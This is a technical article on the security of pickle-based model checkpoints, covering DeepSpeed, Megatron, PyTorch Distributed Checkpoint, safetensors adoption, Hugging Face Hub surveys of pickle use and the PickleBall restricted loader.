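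MMEngine, a training library for computer vision, takes the less drastic approach of maintaining an allowlist of NumPy types and its own `HistoryBuffer` class, which records training statistics. Lightning's developers could do the same for Lightning's own classes, but they can't anticipate what users will add.

### DeepSpeed

Training the 7-billion-parameter model takes at least 98 GB of memory, more than many graphics processors have. DeepSpeed, a library that began at Microsoft, can divide the optimizer state among several processors with a method called ZeRO. With eight processors, each would keep 10.5 GB of the 84 GB of master weights and moments.

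Each process saves its own part in a `.pt` file, so a checkpoint contains many pickle files, which the user has to combine to get a usable model. DeepSpeed's *Model Checkpointing* describes a function that rebuilds the full 32-bit weights, so the user can continue without DeepSpeed or share the model on a hub. A separate script converts a checkpoint to DeepSpeed's "universal" format, which lets a run resume on a different number of processors. According to DeepSpeed, it finds the pieces of each parameter in the processes' files and combines them. Both tools have to open the pickle files first.

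In November 2024, DeepSpeed's *Add explicit parameters for torch.load* prepared the library for PyTorch 2.6 by giving its `torch.load` calls an explicit `weights_only` setting. This preserved their existing behavior and silenced PyTorch's warnings. The developers left changing the setting to true "where necessary" on a to-do list. Upgrading PyTorch does not make the calls set to false any safer.

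The restricted loader would have failed on some of these files anyway. Lightning's function for converting DeepSpeed checkpoints failed with a weights-only error under PyTorch 2.6, so the files contained at least one object outside the allowlist. The user who reported the problem proposed setting `weights_only=False` but said they did not know whether this raised security concerns.

Users of torchsnapshot, another library for saving large checkpoints, had the same trouble. The library had not adapted to PyTorch 2.6, so *python3Packages.torchsnapshot* patched its code to turn the restriction off in the version packaged for Nix, a system for installing software.

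### Megatron and NeMo

Megatron Core is NVIDIA's library for training very large language models. It can split a model in several ways at once, for example by dividing single layers among processors and placing different layers on different machines. NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* describes Megatron Core's checkpoint format, `torch_dist`, which builds on PyTorch's distributed checkpoints and lets a model saved under one split be loaded under another.

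Weights-only loading works for these checkpoints with small additions. Megatron's loader accepts tensors and allowlisted classes. Users may get an error about `argparse.Namespace`, the standard Python object for a program's command-line settings, and NVIDIA tells them to add that class to the allowlist. This loosens the restriction much less than turning it off, since `Namespace` simply holds named values.

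Megatron has also dropped support for optimizer states from versions before 0.14. Dropping support for old finished models would anger users, but few people need to resume a training run from years ago. A framework could therefore change its training format without converting a large stock of old files, an advantage that inference libraries don't have.

NeMo Automodel, NVIDIA's tool for adapting Hugging Face models, writes both safetensors and PyTorch distributed checkpoints, according to NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo Automodel*. Users can upload the safetensors weights directly to the Hub, and a distributed checkpoint can hold the state needed to resume a training run on many processors.

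### PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint

Megatron and several other tools build on PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint (DCP). `torch.save` writes a single file from a single process, which becomes slow when hundreds of processes each hold a piece of the model. DCP lets all the processes write at once and, according to PyTorch, produces at least one file per process.

Suppose four processes each hold 1,024 rows of a table with 4,096 rows, and the user later resumes with only two:

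1. Each of the four processes writes its rows to its own file.
2. DCP writes one more file, `.metadata`, which records the table's full shape and, for every piece, the first row, the number of rows and the file that contains it.
3. When the run resumes, each of the two new processes sets aside memory for 2,048 rows and reads `.metadata`.
4. The first process compares the rows it needs with the list and finds them in the first two files. The other process needs the last two.
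5. Each process reads those pieces directly into its memory.

The metadata file in a PyTorch distributed checkpoint contains little besides names, shapes and positions, which would fit in JSON, but PyTorch writes it as a pickled Python object. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem* imports the pickle module in version 2.7. An anonymous 2026 report, *PyTorch DCP Metadata Pickle Deserialization RCE*, found that version 2.12 still opened the file with `pickle.load` and that a doctored file could run code.

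Weights-only loading doesn't protect the metadata, because it doesn't apply to `pickle.load`. An attacker could replace only the metadata and leave all 98 GB of tensors untouched. Megatron is probably vulnerable in the same way, since NVIDIA's *core.dist checkpointing.strategies.cached metadata filesystem reader* describes its metadata reader as an extension of PyTorch's.

DCP's use of pickle should be easy to fix. One project that reads DCP checkpoints has already replaced `pickle.load` with a restricted unpickler that allows only PyTorch's metadata classes and a few basic types. The list can be short because PyTorch defines what the file contains, which it doesn't do for a Lightning checkpoint. Changing this format would also break fewer compatibility promises than changing `torch.save`, since PyTorch already warns that state dicts saved with DCP may not load in other versions.

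#### Safetensors in DCP

PyTorch listed safetensors support for DCP among the highlights of version 2.8 in 2025 and labeled it unstable. Users can have DCP load or save safetensors files on a local disk, in cloud storage or on the Hub by passing it a different reader or writer.

PyTorch added safetensors support to Distributed Checkpoint (DCP) mainly for convenience. According to PyTorch, people who trained with DCP and shared models through Hugging Face had to write their own converters. The first user of the feature was torchtune, a PyTorch library for refining trained models. Its users had needed separate commands to download the original weights and upload the results.

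At first, the feature did not work well for models split among processes. A safetensors header gives the shape of each tensor in the file, but it has no standard field for recording that a tensor is, say, rows 1,024 to 2,047 of a larger one. PyTorch's developers planned to add a way to record this and a way to merge the pieces into one file for publication. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.checkpoint._backports.hf_storage*, a copy of the feature for older versions of PyTorch, saves the position of each piece as custom metadata and has a function that merges the files. The safetensors specification didn't have to change, because the header already has a field for free-form text.

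The loading code can determine where every piece belongs from the positions in the safetensors headers, so it doesn't need a pickled metadata file. The rest of the training state still has to be stored somewhere. *Train state*, which documents a training library from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a typical division. DCP saves the model and optimizer, and one process writes a separate `train_state.pt` with the step count, the number of tokens seen, the schedule, the random-number states and any extras from the user.

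verl, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, makes the division visible to users. verl's *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training* lists `model`, `optimizer` and `extra` as parts that they can save or load separately. The last of these holds the schedule, the random-number states and, for Megatron, a serialized configuration object. Someone who wants only the weights can leave it out.

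### Safetensors for tensors, JSON for the rest

A framework can avoid pickle altogether by storing tensors in safetensors and plain values in JSON. LeRobot, Hugging Face's library for training robots, did this. It used to keep the optimizer, schedule, random-number states and step count in `training_state.pth` and load them with `weights_only=False`. A comment in the code called this unsafe and proposed safetensors. In *Remove offline training, refactor train.py and logging/checkpointing*, the developers replaced that file with five:

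| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `optimizer_state.safetensors` | The optimizer's tensors |
| `optimizer_param_groups.json` | Learning rate and other optimizer settings |
| `rng_state.safetensors` | Random-number states |
| `scheduler_state.json` | The schedule |
| `training_step.json` | The step count |

Optimizer and random-number states are usually saved with pickle, but safetensors can store both. The optimizer state is a nested dictionary, and safetensors has only one level of names, so LeRobot flattens the dictionary before saving and rebuilds it after loading. The first moment of parameter 0, for instance, gets a single name like `state/0/exp_avg`. Random-number states fit because they are lists of whole numbers, even when Python or NumPy wraps them in something else.

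The language-model training library for MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to PyTorch, similarly stores weights in safetensors, with a file named `common.json` beside them.

JSON can't reproduce every plain value exactly. A tuple comes back as a list, and a dictionary key that was the number 0 comes back as the text "0". The JSON standard has no way to write infinity, which some programs use as the starting value for "lowest error so far". Developers have to handle each of these cases, and a mistake might change the training run slightly without raising an error.

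Splitting a checkpoint into several files also makes saving less reliable. If a job stops halfway through a save, the folder may contain new weights and an old optimizer state. Lightning avoids this by saving its single file atomically, so the file appears only when it is complete. A framework that writes several files needs another way to mark a checkpoint as complete. Most large training runs already have to deal with this, though, because every process writes its own file.

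The method fails on objects whose contents the framework's developers don't know. A user's callback might hold a custom class, a schedule might depend on a Python function, and a data loader might keep a partly used buffer of examples. Someone has to write code to convert each of these to tensors and plain values and back. LeRobot's developers could do this because they wrote the training loop and knew what it contained. Lightning's developers would have to ask all their users to write such code.

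OLMo-core, the library that the Allen Institute for AI uses to train its open language models, moved from safetensors to PyTorch's Distributed Checkpoint (DCP) for its training checkpoints. An early version of its `olmo_core.distributed.checkpoint` module saved model and optimizer state with its own system built on safetensors. Security probably had little to do with either choice. The early system was meant to be fast and to reduce communication between processes. With DCP, PyTorch's developers maintain much of the code for splitting and recombining tensors.

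### Checkpoints that stay in-house

Many developers accept pickle for training checkpoints because the people who load a checkpoint usually created it themselves. An attacker who can replace the checkpoint can often change the training code too, and then a safer file format would not help. This is a good argument for one person working on one computer.

The case for trusting pickled checkpoints is weaker on a shared cluster, where permission to write data and permission to change code are often separate. The security guide from Ascend, Huawei's AI chip business, warns that tampered checkpoints can inject code through pickle and says unauthorized users must not be able to write to the checkpoint folder or the folders above it. A colleague mistakenly given write access there can run code with the rights of whoever resumes the job.

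Automatic resumption makes this easier to exploit. Red Hat's *configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with kubeflow trainerv2* explains that when a training job starts on the company's OpenShift AI platform, the software downloads the latest valid checkpoint from cloud storage, if there is one, and continues from it. This is useful when machines fail at night, but nobody inspects the file first, so anyone with write access to the storage can choose what the job opens. The jobs in Red Hat's example save their checkpoints with transformers, so a current version of the Trainer would block a simple attack, but a framework with an unrestricted loader would run it.

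The ByteDance intern's attack, which mikaylagawarecki cited in PyTorch's announcement, shows that in-house files can be unsafe. The announcement gives too little detail to tell whether the intern could have done the same damage without touching checkpoints, and therefore how much a safer format would have helped.

Many training checkpoints leave the organization that made them. The Trainer normally leaves out the optimizer state when it uploads a model to the Hub, but users can set it to upload the latest full checkpoint or all of them. In the forum thread *Resuming Training from Checkpoints Stored on Hugging Face Hub (without downloading manually)*, a user's script uploads every checkpoint to a private repository and later fetches one to continue the run. Other users publish their checkpoints, as in the 32-process run with 33 small pickle files.

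Someone who resumes a stranger's training run has to load more than the weights. Even if the weights are in safetensors, loading the random-number state file, which is about 16 kB, could run code in older versions of transformers and PyTorch. Someone who only wants to use the model can download just the safetensors and configuration files from the Hub.

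## How many models on Hugging Face still depend on pickle

In two recent counts, 45% and 9% of popular repositories on the Hub contained pickle files. The figures differ mainly because the first count covers models of every age and the second covers only recent ones. Kellas and colleagues reported the higher figure, having surveyed the Hub before building their restricted loader, PickleBall.

### Ten measurements from 2023 to 2025

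Kellas and colleagues examined the Hub at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025 to see whether people had stopped using pickle once safer formats existed. They counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They used two existing datasets for January to October 2023 and collected new data for the last three points, in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025.

In the last measurement, about 7,480 of 16,661 repositories (44.9%) contained at least one pickle file. Repositories with only pickle had more than 400 million downloads that month, and those with both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion, for a total of about 2.1 billion. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between programs that read pickle, reports that the monthly total was 500 million at the start of the same series.

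Much of the fourfold rise probably comes from the growth of the Hub rather than from greater dependence on pickle. The number of repositories above the download threshold rose more than sevenfold in the same period, from 2,296 to 16,661. The survey has no data between October 2023 and August 2024. Transformers began saving in safetensors by default in November 2023, so the survey can't show how quickly publishers responded.

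Earlier estimates of the share of models with pickle ranged from 41% to 55%, which fits the result for March 2025. *PickleFuzzer* cites a higher estimate of 80% for 2023. These studies probably looked at different sets of models, so the figures aren't good evidence of a steady decline.

### Two figures for pickle-only repositories

Kellas and colleagues write that 21% of the models were only in pickle, which would be about 3,500 repositories. But for a later test, they draw on 4,553 pickle-only repositories, or 27% of the total.

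The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its appendix suggests a reason. Files were sorted by extension into pickle, safetensors, GGUF and a group of other formats, which includes TensorFlow's `.h5` and ONNX's `.onnx`. A repository with a `.bin` file and an `.h5` file is therefore not exclusively pickle, but it has no safetensors version either. Such repositories are probably included in the 4,553 but not in the 21%, which would mean there are about 1,050 of them. The larger figure is more useful to someone who works with PyTorch, because an extra TensorFlow file rarely lets them avoid opening the pickle file.

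Sorting by extension also puts some files in the wrong group, which makes the pickle count too low. Kellas and colleagues counted `.ckpt` and `.nemo` among the other formats, although the original Stable Diffusion `.ckpt` checkpoints are pickle files and `.nemo`, an NVIDIA archive format, can contain a pickle checkpoint.

Other files make the count too high. A `.bin` file can contain any kind of data, not just pickles. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of the large language models Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file of training settings. If the weights are in safetensors, the survey counts such a repository as having both formats, even though nobody needs the settings file to run the model.

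### What downloads do not show

The Hub's download statistics don't show which file a program loaded from a repository that has both formats. Transformers loads the safetensors file by default, so many of the 1.7 billion monthly downloads probably didn't involve loading a pickle file. Older software and programs that specify the pickle file by name would still have loaded it.

The 400 million downloads from pickle-only repositories are better evidence of dependence on pickle, because the main version of those repositories had no safetensors file. A few users would instead have received a safetensors copy from one of the conversion bot's open pull requests.

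Download counts are also an unreliable measure of how many people use a model. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what makes models popular, points out that the counts include automated retrievals by software. A company whose servers fetch a model every time they start can add thousands of downloads without adding any users.

### Pickle files that weights-only loading refuses

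A pickle-only model is much less risky if PyTorch's restricted loader accepts it. To find out how often it does, Kellas and colleagues downloaded the pickle files from the 1,500 most popular of their 4,553 pickle-only repositories. They used Fickling to list the callables in each file without running it, then compared them with PyTorch's default allowlist. The download or analysis failed for 74 repositories, leaving 1,426.

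Of these, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that weights-only loading would refuse. They had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the survey, somewhat less than a fifth of all downloads from pickle-only repositories. The refusals came from 36 callables. A few from NumPy and transformers caused most refusals, and the other callables included some from flair, fairseq and YOLOv5.

PyTorch had made weights-only loading the default about two months before that last measurement. Given that result, users who upgraded could keep opening most popular pickle-only models without changing anything, and they gained some protection.

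The true share of unusable models may be lower than 15.4%, because the researchers counted a whole repository even if only one file was refused. Transformers callables are typical of `training_args.bin`, the settings file that the Trainer saves, so some of the 219 repositories probably have weights that load normally. The share could also be higher, because the researchers compared names instead of loading the files. They would have missed classes that appear only during loading, such as the NumPy number type that causes a second error in PyTorch's example.

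### How PickleBall decides what to allow

PickleBall derives an allowlist, called a policy, for each library from its source code. For example, a file saved with flair should need only the classes and functions that flair's code uses to build a model, which don't include functions that run operating-system commands.

Kellas and colleagues illustrate pickle with a toy library in which a class called `Model` keeps its weights in a `Tensor` object. The `Tensor` class has a `__reduce__` method, which tells pickle to call the function `read_weights_to_tensor` during loading. PickleBall's rules would handle this library as follows:

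1. PickleBall starts with `Model`, the class that the library's loading function returns. This class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds it to a list of permitted imports and puts the types of its attributes in a queue. The queue now contains `Tensor`.
2. PickleBall takes `Tensor` from the queue and finds its `__reduce__` method. It adds `read_weights_to_tensor` to the permitted imports and also to a second list, of permitted calls.
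3. It checks the types of the function's arguments. The only argument is a filename, which is plain text and needs no callable. The queue is empty, so the policy is complete.
4. When a user loads a model, a modified pickle machine enforces both lists. A file that tries to call `os.system` fails.

PickleBall keeps separate lists of permitted imports and calls. Pickle can create an object of a given class without calling an arbitrary function, so PickleBall can permit many classes while allowing few calls. Its policy for flair permits 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. The flair models in the researchers' test used 34 of those imports and 6 of those calls. The policies are larger than necessary partly because PickleBall also permits every subclass of a class it finds, since a model might use any of them.

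The analysis can also miss things, because Python programmers don't have to declare the types of their variables and can add attributes to an object at any time. So when a file imports something unexpected, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Many files contain objects left over from training that the program never uses again, which is how 12 of the flair models loaded despite gaps in the policy.

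### PickleBall's results

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. They counted a load as successful only if the model then gave the same output as when loaded with ordinary pickle.

| Library | Purpose of its models | Models tested | Loaded by weights-only loading | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics | Detecting objects | 51 | 0 | 15 |
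| flair | Labeling words in text | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | Working out who is speaking when | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | Detecting objects | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | Generating speech | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 others | Mostly text and speech | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's advantage over weights-only loading comes entirely from the four libraries whose models the latter always rejected. PickleBall did slightly worse with MeloTTS because that library opens another pickle file while the model is running, and that file needs a callable missing from the policy.

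Object-detection models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Many of these failures involved mismatched names. For example, a file might refer to `models.common.Conv` while the policy lists the same class as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. This looks solvable, since Ultralytics' own safe mode translates old names into current ones.

Neither success rate applies to the Hub as a whole. The researchers chose libraries that define their own model classes, which are harder for a fixed allowlist to handle. Weights-only loading therefore had a success rate of only 62.3% here, although it would have accepted every file in 84.6% of the repositories in the larger survey.

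PickleBall also blocked all 84 models in the researchers' malicious set, under every library's policy. Earlier studies had found 82 of these on the Hub, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. ModelScan, Protect AI's scanner, missed nine of the 84. Qin and colleagues later reused the set, inspected one of the models, ran it in isolation and found it harmless, which hardly affects the result.

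A more serious limitation is that nobody designed these files to defeat PickleBall, for instance by combining calls that a policy permits. The files relied on functions such as `eval`, which no policy permits.

PickleBall is also not yet fully automatic. It generates a policy in about 14 seconds and has to do so again only when the library changes. But the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries, in places where their analysis software couldn't follow it. For PyTorch itself, much of which is written in C++, they used PyTorch's existing allowlist instead. Loading took 0.42 milliseconds longer in the median case, but that was compared with a version of the pickle machine written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so users would probably notice a larger slowdown.

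### Counts from 2026

The newest count of pickle files comes from Qin and colleagues, who sampled popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle files in 929 of the 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%. These held 9,544 pickle files, an average of about ten each.

Qin and colleagues also started from file extensions. They then accepted a file as pickle if the Hub's pickle scanner had a valid result for it, and tested the remaining 1,266 files. Of those, 580 turned out not to need pickle, which suggests that extensions are a poor guide, at least for files the Hub fails to scan.

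The difference between 44.9% and 9.3% doesn't mean that owners have been deleting pickle files. The later count leaves out every model from before July 2025, including nearly all of those in the earlier survey. For a rough idea of the combined picture, suppose that all 16,661 repositories from March 2025 were still popular in 2026 and still had the same formats:

7,480 + 929 = 8,409 repositories with pickle

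16,661 + 10,023 = 26,684 repositories in total

8,409 ÷ 26,684 ≈ 32%

This sum shows that the overall share can stay high long after most new models have stopped using pickle. It is not an estimate of that share, because some old models will have lost their users and the sum omits models from the spring of 2025.

Wu and colleagues collected data on all 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. They narrowed the set to 66,909 by removing recent models, those smaller than 300 MiB and those with fewer than two likes. Safetensors was slightly more common among the top 10% by downloads than among the bottom 80%. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.107 for downloads and 0.069 for likes. Longer descriptions and more code examples were more clearly linked to popularity. Wu and colleagues give no percentages for safetensors, so their study can't be compared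 with the other two, but it suggests that few people choose a model for its file format.

Figures for safetensors across the entire Hub vary even more. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) reports more than 700,000 models in the format. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models, reports that only 6.6% of those released with weights use it, which is at most about 132,000 models. The lower figure is presumably based on a much narrower definition of safetensors use, and neither figure is a good basis for estimating how many models still depend on pickle.

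### Who still publishes pickle files

Developers of large language models have mostly moved away from pickle. Kellas and colleagues note that Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out in safetensors, although Meta also provided a pickle version of the earlier Llama 3.1.

Pickle files are more common among smaller models that programmers build into other software. In PickleBall's test set, models for the sentence-transformers library had 204 million downloads in March 2025. Speech-recognition models for the huggingsound library had 56.1 million, Ultralytics models 38.4 million and PyAnnote models 32.6 million. Some of these repositories seem to contain safetensors files too, and one of the sentence-transformers models has "safetensors" in its name. Ultralytics and PyAnnote users are the most exposed of these groups, because PyTorch's default allowlist rejected every model for those two libraries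 in the test.

In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on the Hub were pickle-only. Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel had published more than 500 pickle-only models, but these made up only about one in seven pickle-only repositories, or one in nine by the larger count. Most of the others belonged to publishers who may have fewer people to convert old files and check the results.

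Qin and colleagues name OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM as publishers of pickle files for newer models. The OpenAI repository had 7.2 million downloads a month, the most of any in their count, but they don't identify it, and it may not contain pickle. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, an open language model from August 2025, has a 13.8 GB file called `model.bin` in a folder for Apple computers. GitLink's *gpt oss*, a copy of OpenAI's instructions, describes converting the safetensors weights into the format this file uses. If this is the repository they counted, the scanner may have returned a valid result for a file that resembles pickle only in its extension.

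Two other recent examples are clearer. The pickle file for a weather-forecasting model from ECMWF uses a standard Python function, `partial`, to set up the model's layers. The file for BoltzGen, a protein-design model, refers to a function from a library for tracking statistics such as average error. BoltzGen had about 600,000 downloads a month, and the Hub labeled it unsafe, wrongly according to Qin and colleagues. In both cases the developers seem to have published roughly what their own code saved, without first reducing it to plain tensors.

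Neither study breaks its results down by model age, but pickle's much lower share among new repositories suggests that most pickle files are in old ones. Casey and colleagues found that nearly every old repository that gained a safetensors file also kept its pickle file. Pickle's share will therefore probably fall mainly as people replace old models with new ones, which could take a long time for speech or embedding models that already work well enough.

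### Python code beside safe weights

A repository with safetensors weights can still run code on a user's machine, because a model with a new architecture may need Python code that no library includes yet. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on the Hub, or 1.74%. The study didn't sort these by weight format, but 64.4% were for generating text, where the leading developers have largely adopted safetensors. Publishers created fewer than 100 such repositories a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025. Transformers and diffusers are supposed to run this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The three diffusers flaws that Hugging Face fixed in May 2026 let code run without this setting. The library checked for permission in one step and loaded the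 code in another, according to *facehugger vulnerabilities in hugging face diffusers open door to supply chain attacks* by Zafran, the security firm that found the flaws. Even when the check works, people who want to use one of these models usually have to turn the setting on, and the publisher's code then runs with all the rights of their account.
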